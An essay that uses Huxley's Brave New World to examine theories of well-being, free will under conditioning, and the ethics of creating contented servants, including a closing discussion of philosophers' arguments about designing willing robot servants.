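Mill also separated happiness from contentment. Someone with limited abilities is easily contented because he has a low capacity for enjoyment, while someone with greater abilities will always notice what is missing. Mill thought the second person was still happier, and wrote that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". Mond says that the lower castes are happier, but by this standard he has shown only that they are more contented.

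Helmholtz therefore has a better life than the lift operator, and Gibbs makes this easier to believe. He says a dissatisfied Socrates need not be having a bad time, since he may be absorbed in the early stages of working something out. This fits Helmholtz, who laughs when he hears about the islands and asks Mond for "a thoroughly bad climate" because he thinks storms would help him write. Gibbs also traces Mill's idea back to Plato and Aristotle. Aristotle held that nobody would choose to keep a child's mind for life, however much he enjoyed what children enjoy. Mond describes the Epsilons in almost these terms, as living in an invisible bottle of "infantile and embryonic fixations".

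Lenina's usual evenings rank low, because the feelies and sex are mostly pleasures of touch, which people share with animals. Her feeling for John would rank higher, although it makes her wretched. The lift operator's delight in the sunshine on the roof is a harder case. Gibbs thinks Mill might have to class a child's simple pleasure in bright colours as lower, and the same would presumably go for the lift operator's delight. That seems harsh, because it is the best moment we see him have.

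The standard objection to Mill is that he can't rank pleasures like this and remain a hedonist. If higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, then whether Helmholtz feels better than Lenina is a question of fact, and on many days he probably doesn't. If they are better in some other way, then something besides pleasure makes a life good. Scholars disagree about which of these Mill meant. R. C. Cross and A. D. Woozley praised him for not claiming that the higher pleasures are more pleasant, but Gibbs points out that he called them more valuable "merely as a pleasure", which comes close to that claim. Gibbs's reading keeps Mill a hedonist, but it means Mond could in principle prove him wrong by making the feelies good enough. Mill's test also needs judges who know both kinds of pleasure, and finding them in the World State is a separate problem.

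### Getting what you want

Desire theory reverses Mill's ranking. The lift operator wants little, and he seems to get all of it except more time on the roof. Lenina gets almost everything she wants except John. Helmholtz has had enormous success, but he has come to think of sport, women and committees as second best, and he most wants to write something important. Farrell describes him as so deprived of experience that he can't understand his own gifts. Nothing in London can help him find out what he has to say, so his strongest desire goes unmet.

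The World State raises the share of its citizens' desires that are met by giving them more of what they want and by making them want less. The second method can look like cheating. The English philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by imagining someone who offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. The drug gives you no pleasure, but you will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and you will always have a supply. If satisfying each strong desire makes a life better, the injections would improve yours, which is hard to believe.

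Parfit suggested counting only people's preferences about their lives as a whole. Most people would prefer not to become addicts, even with a reliable supply of the drug, so addicting them and then supplying them no longer looks like an improvement. But this does little to show that Lenina's life isn't good, because her conditioning also shaped her preferences about her life as a whole. It made her glad not to be an Epsilon, and an Epsilon's conditioning would have made her equally glad to be one.

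Some desire theorists accept that Lenina and the lift operator are doing well. Many people are attracted to desire theory because it doesn't let outsiders decide what is good for somebody else, and it loses that advantage if outsiders can dismiss any desires whose history they dislike. These theorists can also attribute our unease to what the state did to the lift operator in the Hatchery. That may have been a terrible wrong, and yet his life may now be going well, just as a person can live well after an injury.

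Others add a condition about how a desire arose. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster argued that when people's wants shrink, without their noticing, to fit what is available, satisfying those wants is a poor measure of how well they are doing. He did not object to people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. The World State goes further than the fable by conditioning people so that they never want what they can't have.

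But such a strict condition would rule out nearly every desire the lift operator has. We then couldn't say that his life goes well when he gets what he wants, or badly when he doesn't. Yet he would surely be worse off if the lift gave him an electric shock every time he touched the controls. Giving conditioned desires less weight would be more plausible than ignoring them. How much less depends partly on whether they are really his own, which is a question about freedom as much as welfare.

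### Informed and autonomous happiness

The Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner put a similar condition on happiness. He described being happy as having "a certain kind of positive attitude toward your life", a definition Veenhoven quotes and follows. This attitude involves both judging that your life is going well and feeling good about it. But in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), Sumner argued that happiness counts as welfare only when it is authentic, meaning the person is informed and autonomous. She is informed if she isn't missing facts that would change how she feels about her life. She is autonomous if her attitude doesn't rest on values that other people have manipulated her into holding.

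Lenina does better on information than one might expect. She works in the Hatchery, so she knows how the state makes people, and it doesn't bother her. She has seen old age, motherhood and religion at first hand on the Reservation, and she couldn't wait to get home. She knows no history or literature, and more knowledge might change her mind, but much of her happiness survives what she has learned. But she clearly fails on autonomy, because the state taught her to approve of her life through a loudspeaker under her pillow while she slept.

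Helmholtz grew up with loudspeakers too, but he has begun to judge his life by standards they didn't teach him. When he chooses the Falklands, he understands roughly what he is giving up and why. By Sumner's conditions, his later happiness therefore counts for more than Lenina's, even if hers feels stronger. The lift operator presumably fails both conditions.

The main objection is that we can learn very little about the lift operator from Sumner's view. Sumner thought that we should normally take people's word for how their lives are going, unless they fail his conditions. If the lift operator fails them, we lose our usual reason for believing that he is doing well, but we don't learn that he is doing badly. We would need to ask what he would think of his life if he were well informed and free from conditioning. But a man who could answer that would have needed more oxygen as an embryo and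 a different childhood, and it is not clear that he would be the same person. Animals and babies raise the same difficulty, because they are not autonomous and yet it is better for them to be happy than to suffer.

### What is missing

An objective-list theorist can assess the lift operator's life without guessing what he would say about it. If the list includes knowledge, deep attachment and achievement, his life lacks a great deal. He understands almost nothing about the world, and he has no family. He may have friends among his twins, but Huxley doesn't tell us. His work requires no skill, so it gives him little to achieve.

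Lenina has some of the goods on an objective list of what makes a life go well. She is competent at her job, and she and Fanny are real friends. But she knows nothing of the past, and her society treats lasting love as a bad habit. Farrell calls her taste for seeing the same man repeatedly her only dissident trait, and on an objective list it is one of the best things about her.

Helmholtz has the most of all three goods, although less achievement than his success suggests. Mond admires the "enormous ingenuity" it takes to make works of art out of almost nothing, so Helmholtz's work is skilled, but Helmholtz thinks it idiotic to write when there is nothing to say. If achievement requires a worthwhile aim as well as skill, writing slogans for the state is a minor achievement. His friendships with Bernard and John, and his discovery of *Romeo and Juliet*, improve his life more than his work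 does.

The usual complaint about such lists is that they only repeat their authors' tastes, and Huxley's essays lend it support. In passages that Farrell quotes, he wrote that the valuable things in life are "precisely the unnecessary ones", and he argued in "The Boundaries of Utopia" that some experiences are precious only because few people can have them. He called Los Angeles "the City of Dreadful Joy", and said that a day in California made you long for the slums of Dostoevsky's St Petersburg. Given these opinions, it is unsurprising that he invented a vulgar utopia and missed Shakespeare in it. The novel's lift operator might write a different list, with sunshine first.

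The complaint about literary taste works better against Shakespeare than against love. Nobody taught Lenina to want one man, and the state used years of sleep-teaching to stop her from wanting one. If attachment were merely a literary taste, it should be easier to suppress. Veenhoven also reports that married people tend to be happier everywhere, although cultures differ in how much they value marriage.

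This defence, though, supports the list by appealing to what people want and enjoy, which the objective-list theorist was supposed not to need. It also doesn't help with the lift operator, who shows no sign of wanting love or knowledge. For him, the theorist has to say that these things are simply good, and that no further argument is available. Hedonists can't offer a further argument for the value of pleasure either, so if this is a weakness, they share it.

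### Russell's doubts about his own disgust

Bertrand Russell called his 1932 review of the novel "We Don't Want to Be Happy". He joked that Huxley was trying "to make us sad by the contemplation of a world without sadness". He could never feel that the World State was an improvement, but he wasn't sure that his disgust was a good reason to reject it.

According to the passages in Nicol, Russell traced part of the feeling to the idea of scientists moulding people. He argued that this objection is irrational, because every child is moulded by something. Natural causes shape the embryo, accidental pleasures and pains shape the infant's tastes, and moral propaganda is meant to shape the older child's character. We accept all this, Russell said, and "only object when it is done well". He concluded that we are clinging to an illusion of freedom and would find life intolerable if we lost it, while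 the people of the World State live comfortably without it.

If Russell is right, Elster and Sumner have a problem, because it is hard to discount Lenina's happiness on account of her upbringing without discounting everyone else's. Nicol thinks Russell went wrong by equating the ordinary influences on a child with rebuilding the child biologically. This reply is strong for the lift operator, since no sermon or school affects a child the way oxygen deprivation affects an embryo. It is weaker for Lenina, because most of what the novel tells us about her upbringing is repetition, reward and disapproval, which families and schools also use, though much less thoroughly.

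## Are people free if their desires were made for them?

Lenina is sure that she is free, whatever Russell thought about freedom being an illusion, and in an ordinary sense she is. She doesn't want another summer at the North Pole, where the hotel has too few squash courts, so she goes to New Mexico. Nobody forces her to do anything, and very little stops her from doing what she wants. Yet most readers feel that she is not free, and philosophers of free will have used the novel to work out whether they are right.

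Bernard has the same feeling in chapter 6 of Huxley's novel. While flying with Lenina, he stops his helicopter over the Channel and switches off the radio so that they can look at the sea. He says it makes him feel "more me", and less like a cell in the social body. He wonders what it would be like to be free and "not enslaved by my conditioning". Lenina, in tears, insists that she is already free. He asks whether she wouldn't like to be happy in her own way instead of everybody else's, and she says she doesn't know what he means.

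### Doing what you want

In *Four Views on Free Will* (2007), Fischer, Kane and colleagues define determinism as the thesis that at any time the universe has exactly one physically possible future. Compatibilists think that people could be free even if determinism were true. According to the course slides *Kane on Free Will and Determinism* (2009), the classical compatibilists (Hobbes, Locke, Hume and Mill) took freedom to be the power to do what you want, without obstacles such as physical restraint, coercion or compulsion. On this view it doesn't matter what caused your wants, so long as nothing stops you from acting on them.

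The World State is an awkward case for this view, which implies that the Controllers make people freer by limiting their wants to what they can have.

We might object that Lenina could not have lived any other way. Classical compatibilists held that a person could have done otherwise if wanting to would have led them to choose otherwise, and choosing otherwise would have led them to do it. Lenina passes this test. Bernard first suggested a walk in the Lake District, and she would have gone if she had wanted to.

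But people with crippling phobias pass it too. The slides include the philosopher Michael McKenna's case of Danielle, who can't touch a blond Labrador because of a traumatic childhood experience. She would touch the dog if she wanted to, but the trauma has left her unable to want to. Huxley's Deltas have the same problem with roses, except that a nurse caused their trauma deliberately. It would be odd to call a grown Delta free to pick a rose just because he would pick one if he wanted to.

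### Control without force

The American philosopher Robert Kane thinks that free will is incompatible with determinism, and he uses the World State to argue for this. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), he distinguishes two ways of controlling people. One is to use force or threats to make them act against their will. The other, which he calls covert non-constraining control, is to arrange things beforehand so that they want and choose what you intend. John Martin Fischer's review, *The Significance of Free Will by Robert Kane* (2000), gives the example of a dictator who shapes his citizens by brainwashing, hypnosis, conditioning or drugs.

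The World State is less secretive than the word "covert" suggests. Students tour the Hatchery, and Lenina works in it. But people don't notice the effect on themselves. When Lenina remarks that progress is lovely, she thinks she is giving her opinion, but Bernard recognizes a sentence she was taught with five hundred repetitions, once a week, from thirteen to seventeen.

Kane says that people like Lenina have surface freedoms, such as buying what they like and travelling where they please, but lack freedom of the will, which involves control over one's own desires. He says the same about the members of the commune in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948). Skinner, a behavioural psychologist, meant the commune to be attractive. Its founder, Frazier, explains that when an emotion such as jealousy is no longer useful, "we proceed to eliminate it". He considers the commune the freest place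 on earth, because nobody there uses force and the members have learned since childhood to want only what they can have.

Kane is right that the two places have this in common, but the children of Walden Two learn to control their impulses. In one exercise, tired and hungry children have to stand in front of bowls of hot soup for five minutes before eating. Lenina learned the opposite, "Never put off till to-morrow the fun you can have to-day", from two hundred repetitions, twice a week, between the ages of fourteen and sixteen and a half. When Bernard tells her that he wants to try "arresting my impulses", he wants to do what the children of Walden Two practise. People who can wait have more say over which of their desires they act on, so conditioning can increase someone's control over her life as well as reduce it.

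Kane thinks people have free will only if they are ultimately responsible for what they do, which means the source of their actions must lie in them. He imagines a young man on trial for a fatal robbery. As we hear about the neglect and abuse in his childhood, we shift some of the blame to his parents, but we still wonder whether he played any part in becoming the person he is. Lenina seems to have played very little part in becoming who she is.

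Kane uses this to argue against compatibilism. If determinism is true, everyone's desires come from causes outside them, just as Lenina's do. Compatibilists must either accept that people under covert control can be free, or explain why control by other people takes away freedom when natural causes don't. Kane doubts that they can explain this, because if the causes work in the same way, it shouldn't matter whether a person started them.

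In one of the Director's stories, sleep-teaching was discovered when the parents of a small boy called Reuben Rabinovitch left the radio on by mistake, and he woke up reciting a lecture by George Bernard Shaw in a language he didn't understand. If another family left a radio on for twelve years and their child absorbed Lenina's slogans by accident, the child's opinions would be no more her own than Lenina's are. Planning makes one difference, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in *Elbow Room* (1984). A controller can check the results and correct them, but past events don't do this. The Director monitors Bernard's evenings and threatens to send him to Iceland, while nobody would check on the child with the radio.

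Fischer accepts Kane's point that it makes no difference whether a person or nature starts the process. But he thinks compatibilists can still say that some kinds of process take away freedom and others don't. Before his version, we should consider a simpler proposal that ignores the past.

### Approving of your own desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) that people are special because they have desires about their desires. He compared two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wishes the craving would not move him to act. The other is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded. Neither can resist the drug, but Frankfurt thought the second addict takes it freely, because he is acting on the desire he wants to act on.

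Bernard resembles the unwilling addict. In Amsterdam he turns down a raspberry sundae with soma in it, saying he would rather be himself and "nasty" than somebody else and "jolly." That night he swallows four tablets and goes to bed with Lenina. The next day he tells her that he didn't want the evening to end like that, and that they had behaved like infants. Lenina wanted the evening to end as it did and approves of such desires, so on Frankfurt's account she acted freely and Bernard didn't.

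This result seems wrong, because the state gave Lenina her approval as well as her desires. The Hatchery gives future tropical workers a bodily liking for heat, and staff upstairs then teach their minds to "endorse the judgment of their bodies". Asking whether Lenina also approves of her approval doesn't help, because sleep-teaching could produce that second approval too.

Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He held that it makes no difference how people came to have their desires or to identify with them. Even if a manipulator gave someone an entirely new character, he argued, she would be responsible for what she then did, because circumstances we don't control shape all of us. This position is consistent, but it implies that the state could make Lenina freer by curing her reluctance to be promiscuous with a few more months of sleep-teaching, which is hard to believe.

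Other compatibilists have a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how critics construct cases in which a person meets all of a compatibilist's conditions for freedom, but only because someone else manipulated them.

### Looking at where the desire came from

An obvious remedy is to add a condition about the past, as several philosophers have done. We can test their proposals on Lenina, whom most readers take to be a Beta, though Huxley never states her caste.

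In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. She must also be able to reflect on that development without interference. Lenina was asleep when she acquired many of her desires, so she couldn't resist. She now knows how the state did it and doesn't object. But the state has discouraged the kind of reflection that Christman requires. When Bernard worries about the future, she recites "Was and will make me ill" and recommends soma. Even Bernard squirms when the Director reminisces about a trip he took more than twenty years ago. By Christman's standard, Lenina's desires are not autonomous, because she has learned to avoid thinking about where they came from.

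Alfred Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), imagined a philosopher called Beth who is less hard-working than her colleague Ann. Their dean has brainwashers secretly give Beth Ann's values, and she wakes up devoted to her work and approving of her devotion. Mele thought that Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her values and left her with ones she can't get rid of. Sleep-teaching also gives a Beta her values without using her judgment, but it starts when she is a toddler and has no adult judgment to bypass. Every child acquires some values before she can assess them, so bypassing alone can't be what makes Lenina unfree. It matters more whether she can get rid of these values as an adult.

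Fischer's own answer, developed with Mark Ravizza in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), is that people are morally responsible for what they do when they act from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone deliberating about a job offer would usually decide differently if she learned the salary was much lower, while someone with an overwhelming compulsion would not respond to reasons like that. People make these processes their own as they grow up, by coming to see themselves as agents whom others can fairly praise or blame. Fischer thinks this is possible even if determinism is true. In his reply to Kane, he says that a brain under a covert neurologist's control would not respond to reasons properly, and that it would be no better if the same thing happened without a neurologist.

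Lenina responds to reasons when she chooses a holiday or decides whether to risk a second injection. But when Bernard questions how people live, she replies with slogans. Huxley writes that she tried "to stop the ears of her mind" and was "determined to preserve her incomprehension intact". She wouldn't have to try so hard if she really couldn't understand him, so she may have more capacity for freedom than her answers suggest.

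Kane could reply that a better Hatchery would produce people who respond to reasons about everything and still choose what the Controllers want. Fischer and Ravizza would then have to rely on their condition that the process behind a choice is the person's own. A Beta might satisfy it, since she grows up thinking that others can fairly blame her for bad manners. But a Controller who made people this responsive to reasons would risk them hearing a good argument against him.

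### "Inside a bottle"

Mond has a reply to all of this in chapter 16. After describing the Epsilon's invisible bottle, he adds that each of us "goes through life inside a bottle", and that Alphas merely have enormous ones. If nobody chooses the influences that formed them, Lenina is in the same position as everyone else.

The American philosopher Derk Pereboom makes a careful version of this argument, though for a different purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* discusses his four cases, in each of which a man commits the same murder after the same sort of deliberation. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate his brain directly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trained him so rigorously as a child that he couldn't resist the training. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe.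 Pereboom argues that no difference between neighbouring cases is large enough to make the man responsible in one and not in the other. He concludes that the man is not responsible in any of them, because his actions all trace back to conditions beyond his control.

The World State belongs somewhere around the second and third cases. But even if Pereboom is right that none of us ultimately deserves blame, it still matters that some people can reconsider what they want and change their lives as a result, and others can't. Mond himself relies on this difference. He says an Epsilon "can't help himself", whereas Alphas can choose freely within limits and would suffer in a smaller bottle. His own superiors gave him a choice between going to an island and joining the Controllers' Council, and he knew what each would involve. His remark shows that nobody's freedom is unlimited, but it doesn't justify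 giving some people so much less of it.

Bernard's rebellion also has causes he didn't choose. Fanny thinks somebody put alcohol in his blood-surrogate by mistake, and Henry compares him to a rhinoceros, which can't learn tricks. They may be right, but an accidental cause doesn't make his doubts unreasonable. He is freer than Lenina because he can recognize a slogan and ask whether he agrees with it. He does this imperfectly, since he only imagines that he has got rid of his conditioned dislike of talking about the past. But he is less free than she is to act as he would like, which is partly why he is miserable.

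### Lenina's upbringing and an ordinary one

To answer Russell's point about moulding, we need to compare the World State's methods with an ordinary upbringing in more detail.

The Hatchery's planners use a card index that fills eighty-eight cubic metres to work out how many people of each type they need, then order the embryos. Few parents have a child to fill a vacancy, though some farmers and kings have come close. Parents can also change their plans when they learn what their child is like, whereas the World State treats a child who doesn't fit as a production fault. Still, this is a difference of degree, because many families have forced children into careers that didn't suit them.

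Education usually adds to what children can do, while some of the World State's methods take abilities away. But real societies have also deliberately kept people ignorant. Several American states once made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, and making Deltas afraid of books is a more thorough version of the same policy. Only starving embryos of oxygen is different in kind, since no later education could undo it, and Lenina seems to have escaped it.

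Many people abandon the religion they grew up with, though many others never manage to. The Director says that the nurses have "unalterably conditioned" the Deltas' reflexes, and Linda, whom he remembers as a Beta-Minus, seems to support his claim that conditioning lasts. After more than twenty years in the pueblo, she still wanted what London had taught her to want. But conditioning doesn't always work so well. The Director learned in his sleep that the social body persists although its cells may change, yet he still dreams about searching for Linda in the mountains. Conditioning therefore seems harder to escape than an ordinary upbringing, but this too is a difference of degree, although a large one.

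An ordinary upbringing differs from the World State's conditioning in allowing rival influences. A child in London in 1932 might hear one thing from her mother, another from her teacher and something else from a library book. None of these influences was neutral, but they disagreed, so she had to do some of the choosing herself. Lenina hears the same opinions from her friends, her employer and the loudspeaker. Some strict religious communities aim for this, and a small child in one might be no freer than Lenina. But those communities have neighbours, and a member with doubts can go and live among them. The World State covers the planet, apart from some islands that it controls and reservations behind electric fences. The societies therefore differ in kind, even if the freedom of two children raised in them sometimes differs only in degree.

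Rival influences don't guarantee that people will change their minds. Linda met them only as an adult, from people who whipped her, and Lenina's visit to the pueblo made her long for London. People probably need to hear disagreement while they are young, from people they trust, to learn how to weigh one view against another. That would explain why the World State starts with babies. It also suggests that Russell was too quick to say that we only object to moulding when it is done well, because the World State does it well partly by making sure that nobody else can influence its citizens.

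Bernard can't easily give Lenina the freedom he wants for himself. If he erased her slogans overnight, he would be treating her as the brainwashers treated Beth. He can talk to her and turn off the radio for a few minutes, but she hates it and begs him to take her home, and he does.

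## Is it wrong to make people who are content to serve?

Bernard can argue with Lenina, but nobody in Huxley's novel argues with an Epsilon. It would do little good, because the Hatchery has taken away most of the intelligence an Epsilon would need to answer. For an Epsilon like the lift operator, it is more useful to ask whether the people who made him wronged him.

It is hard to say what the lift operator could complain about. He seems content with his work, and Mond says that an Epsilon doesn't experience his sacrifices as sacrifices. Promotion to an Alpha's job would presumably make him as wretched as an Alpha would be in his. Nor would he have been better off if the state had made an Alpha instead of him, since that Alpha would have been someone else. If his life contains more good than bad, his makers seem to have benefited him without taking anything from him.

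### Ordering the embryos

Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons*. One of his examples is a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a baby. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start, though the child's life is still worth living. We want to tell her that she should have waited for the child's sake, but if she had waited, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Her actual child has lost nothing, because the only alternative was never to exist. Yet most people think she had a good reason to wait. If they are right, an act can be open to moral objection even though it makes nobody worse off.

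This problem arises whenever the Hatchery's officials, called Predestinators, order embryos. If they had ordered one fewer batch of Epsilons and some extra Betas, technicians would have used different eggs. The lift operator would never have existed, so the change would not have given him a better life. The same goes for Bokanovsky's Process. An egg left alone becomes one adult. If it yields 72 embryos, at least 71 of them owe their existence to the X-rays, cold and alcohol that made it bud, so they can hardly complain that the technicians interfered.

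Ordering Epsilons may therefore harm nobody, but it can still be a bad choice. Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. The American philosopher Steve Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, accepts that people who judge acts by their results would choose the better life in such a case. But he thinks adding a contented servant to the world is different when nobody else would have taken that place. He argues that adding a simple but happy life doesn't make the world worse, because otherwise every dolphin would make it a little worse.

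This distinction counts against the World State. The Director tells his students that their business is to "stabilize the population", so each Epsilon takes a place that could have gone to someone with a richer life. The Cyprus experiment, which Mond would cite in reply, is a weak reason for creating more than a billion lower-caste people.

Comparing possible people in this way has awkward consequences. Petersen notes that if we always had to choose the better life, parents would have a duty to improve their children's genes as soon as technology allowed. If we say that adding contented lives is always fine, we move towards what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. A state could then justify almost any number of Epsilons. Petersen admits he has no solution.

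Even if Parfit's suggestion is right, it shows only that the planners made the world worse than it could have been, not that the lift operator has a complaint of his own.

### Slowing the pump

The state keeps altering its embryos after it has ordered them. In the first chapter, a Beta-Minus mechanic works along a row of bottles at Metre 320, slowing each pump with a spanner. The bottles move eight metres a day, so these embryos have been travelling for forty days. Long before this, workers labelled each bottle with the embryo's heredity, date of fertilization and Bokanovsky Group. If the mechanic left the pump alone, the same embryo would grow up with a better brain.

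So "he would not have existed otherwise" can excuse the planners' order but not the mechanic's work, because this embryo could have been given more oxygen. The Director confirms that the oxygen matters when he tells a student that an Epsilon embryo needs "an Epsilon environment as well as an Epsilon heredity". With a full supply, the lift operator might not have been as clever as Helmholtz, but he would have been cleverer than he is.

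All this assumes that the embryo and the lift operator are the same individual, which some philosophers would deny. If we are living organisms, he was once that embryo, and the mechanic injured him. If we are minds, he did not yet exist at forty days, and the mechanic may have helped to decide which person would exist. Petersen's *Designing People to Serve* (2011) discusses a similar puzzle about a robot body that engineers could program either to sculpt or to do laundry. If the robot is its body, programming it for laundry could harm it. But then taking the body apart before programming it would harm it too, which he finds absurd. He leaves readers to work out what this means for living creatures.

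We can judge the mechanic without deciding when a person begins. A woman who drinks heavily early in pregnancy may leave her child with brain damage. Few people would tell the child that no harm was done because a sober mother would have had a different child. The comparison is close because the Hatchery also gives alcohol to Delta and Epsilon embryos.

Mond could argue that depriving the lift operator of oxygen was a kindness, and it may have made him happier in the lift by leaving him too dull to mind. It still harmed him, because the same government decided that he would spend his life there. Similarly, a jailer who blinded a man so that he would not miss the light during a life sentence in the dark would still have injured him, because the jailer could have left his eyes alone and opened the door.

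Hedonists might not accept this, because they would want to know whether the cleverer man would have had more pleasure.

If the lift operator would have had no more pleasure otherwise, hedonists would have to say that the mechanic did him no harm. Many readers will think this is wrong, and they can fairly count it as a reason to doubt hedonism.

Technicians also sterilise most of the female embryos. They let at most thirty per cent develop normally and give the rest a dose of male sex hormone every 24 metres, which also leaves them slightly inclined to grow beards. These women will probably never want children, but the technicians have still taken an ability away from individuals who already existed.

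### Wronging someone without harming him

If the state gave up this tampering and instead chose eggs that would grow into dull, contented people, nobody would be worse off than they could have been. We would then have to say what, if anything, was still wrong.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery. The child's life is worth living, and the child would not otherwise have existed, but Kavka thought the couple acted wrongly. Adam Bales (2024) agrees in *Against Willing Servitude*, and gives an everyday example of wronging someone without harming them. While a woman is in the restroom, her husband changes her restaurant order to something healthier. She may end up no worse off, but he has still wronged her. Kavka's case is closer to the lift operator's than the restaurant case is, because the wife already had wishes for her husband to override,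 while the child and the lift operator had none before they existed.

One explanation of what is wrong in such cases is domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel whenever he liked. Mond's government could halve the lift operator's soma tomorrow, and the operator could not vote or leave, or even understand the decision. But this objection is about how the state treats Epsilons after it has made them, so a state that made Epsilons and then gave them secure rights would avoid much of it.

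The castes are also an insult to equal standing. The state creates some people to rank below others, and teaches the others to look down on them. The lift operator may never notice, but people can be insulted without knowing it. This objection does not imply that he matters less because he is less intelligent, or that parents wrong a child with an intellectual disability by having that child. The World State wants some people to be less able so that others can have servants, and parents don't usually want that for their child.

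The makers show their motives most clearly when they are not trying to justify themselves. When the Savage asks why they don't make everybody an Alpha, Mond first answers that "we have no wish to have our throats cut". Henry Foster tells the students that "in Epsilons we don't need human intelligence". He also describes an experiment in Mombasa that produced people who were full-grown at six and a half. It failed because they were too stupid even for Epsilon work, and nobody asks whether they were happy.

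A selfish motive doesn't always make it wrong to create someone. Farmers have often had children partly because they needed help on the farm, and many loved those children and let them leave. The motive matters more when it determines what the child will be able to want. Bales suspects that a maker can choose someone's goals without damaging their autonomy if the maker cares about their flourishing and leaves them free to decide how to pursue it, but the Predestinators do neither.

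### Servants who enjoy serving

Philosophers have debated a similar question about artificial people, and some use Huxley's castes to test their arguments. Petersen argues that it is permissible to build robots who are full persons and want to serve us. In 2007 he took the Deltas as the main objection to his view. If it is permissible to design willing robots, it seems permissible to design willing humans too, and the Deltas make that look repulsive.

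Petersen replies that it is hard to find a reason to condemn designing human servants that also applies to robots. A follower of Aristotle might say that humans have a natural way to live and that engineering keeps the Deltas from it, but robots have no natural way to live. A follower of Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means, faces a dilemma. If the servant can govern its own life, we respect it by letting it do the laundry it loves. If it can't, we can't wrong it, just as we can't wrong a washing machine. The lift operator fits badly into this dilemma, since he may not be able to govern his life but, unlike a washing machine, he can be delighted by sunshine.

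In his later paper, Petersen imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that can make a person to almost any specification. He starts with cases that are hard to object to, such as making somebody like us or somebody with a passion for mathematics. He then considers a person who loves helping others above everything else. Evolution might produce such people one day, and it would not be wrong to give birth to one, so Petersen sees no reason to object to making an exact copy with the machine. He goes on to defend making a person who loves laundry, though he admits that this case recalls Huxley's "gruesome" Delta caste.

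Mark Walker had already objected to this kind of design in a 2006 essay. He imagined a robot nanny, the Mary Poppins 3000, whose highest goal is to look after your children and who begs you for the chance. According to Petersen, Walker called her a "happy slave" because her makers had robbed her of the ability to choose her own life plan. Petersen answers that we don't choose what we are born wanting either, so a robot born with a passion for childcare can be as free as one born with a passion for sculpture.

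Petersen's defence has limits that the World State ignores. He thinks a robot who loses interest in laundry must be free to stop, and he says it is clearly wrong to engineer an existing person into a less fulfilling life than they would have had. The Delta babies already exist, and already like roses, when the nurses shock them. The embryos at Metre 320 exist too, if we accept that they are the people they will become. So his argument might excuse a society that designed Deltas from scratch, but it does not excuse the Hatchery. He isn't certain even about the buttons he defends, and says he sometimes can't shake the feeling that something is "ethically fishy".

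In a 2020 paper, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza tried to identify what is wrong with creating contented servants. Bales reports that they were mainly concerned with artificial servants that would give up their own existence to satisfy trivial human wishes. Such a servant fails to recognize that it matters as much as the people it serves, and so lacks self-respect. Petersen mentions a similar creature from Douglas Adams's comic novels, a cow-like animal that wants diners to eat it, and thinks that creating it would probably be wrong. But the self-respect argument gives little reason to object to servants who would never sacrifice themselves for something trivial.

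Bales wants an argument that covers those servants as well. He begins with the Delta babies and their flowers, then describes artificial servants who are much better off than Deltas. They are about as intelligent as we are, enjoy their work, do nothing immoral and could leave at any time. Nobody brainwashed them, because they wanted to serve from the start. Bales thinks creating them would still impair their autonomy.

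Bales's first reason is that the servants have no wishes of their own. They want to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room, a kind of desire Bales calls derivative. He compares them with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife so devoted to her husband that she buys the clothes he prefers and invites the guests he wants, though most wives like this would still have some wishes of their own. Bales thinks that people whose every aim comes from somebody else's wishes don't govern themselves or respect themselves properly.

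Bales's other reason is that we fail to respect someone's agency if we shape their desires to make them a tool for satisfying our own. He isn't worried about the causes that shaped the rest of us, because physics and evolution can't disrespect anybody and parents usually don't. He rejects the stronger view of Maciej Musiał, who argued in 2017 that choosing a creature's desires before it exists is enough to impair its autonomy.

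The non-identity problem applies here too, since the servants would otherwise not exist. Bales replies with an idea from the philosopher Doran Smolkin, who held that creating someone can wrong them if their life will lack some of the central goods people need to flourish. If autonomy is one of those goods, both Kavka's slave child and the willing servant have a complaint, even if they are glad to be alive. Bales says this doesn't condemn enslaved parents for having children, partly because people have a strong right to raise children and partly because he suspects that whoever is responsible for the missing good is the one who does wrong.

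Bales thinks there are strong moral reasons against making willing servants, but that other reasons could outweigh them. His argument assumes that autonomy depends on a person's history and on how others treat them. Petersen's argument about exact copies assumes the opposite, that two people who are identical in every molecule must be equally free. Mele's case of Beth, whose brainwashers gave her Ann's values, suggests that Bales is right about autonomy, but people who think Beth is as free as Ann will side with Petersen.

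Bales starts with the Deltas, but part of his argument fits them poorly. The lower castes want many things unrelated to serving, including games, sex, the feelies and soma, and the lift operator wants the roof. Mond says that they like their work because it is easy, and he never says that they long to please Alphas. They resemble labradors, which love fetching but also have wishes of their own, and Bales uses those other wishes to explain why breeding labradors isn't wrong in the way that making willing servants is. His argument about why the makers chose these desires applies to the castes much better.

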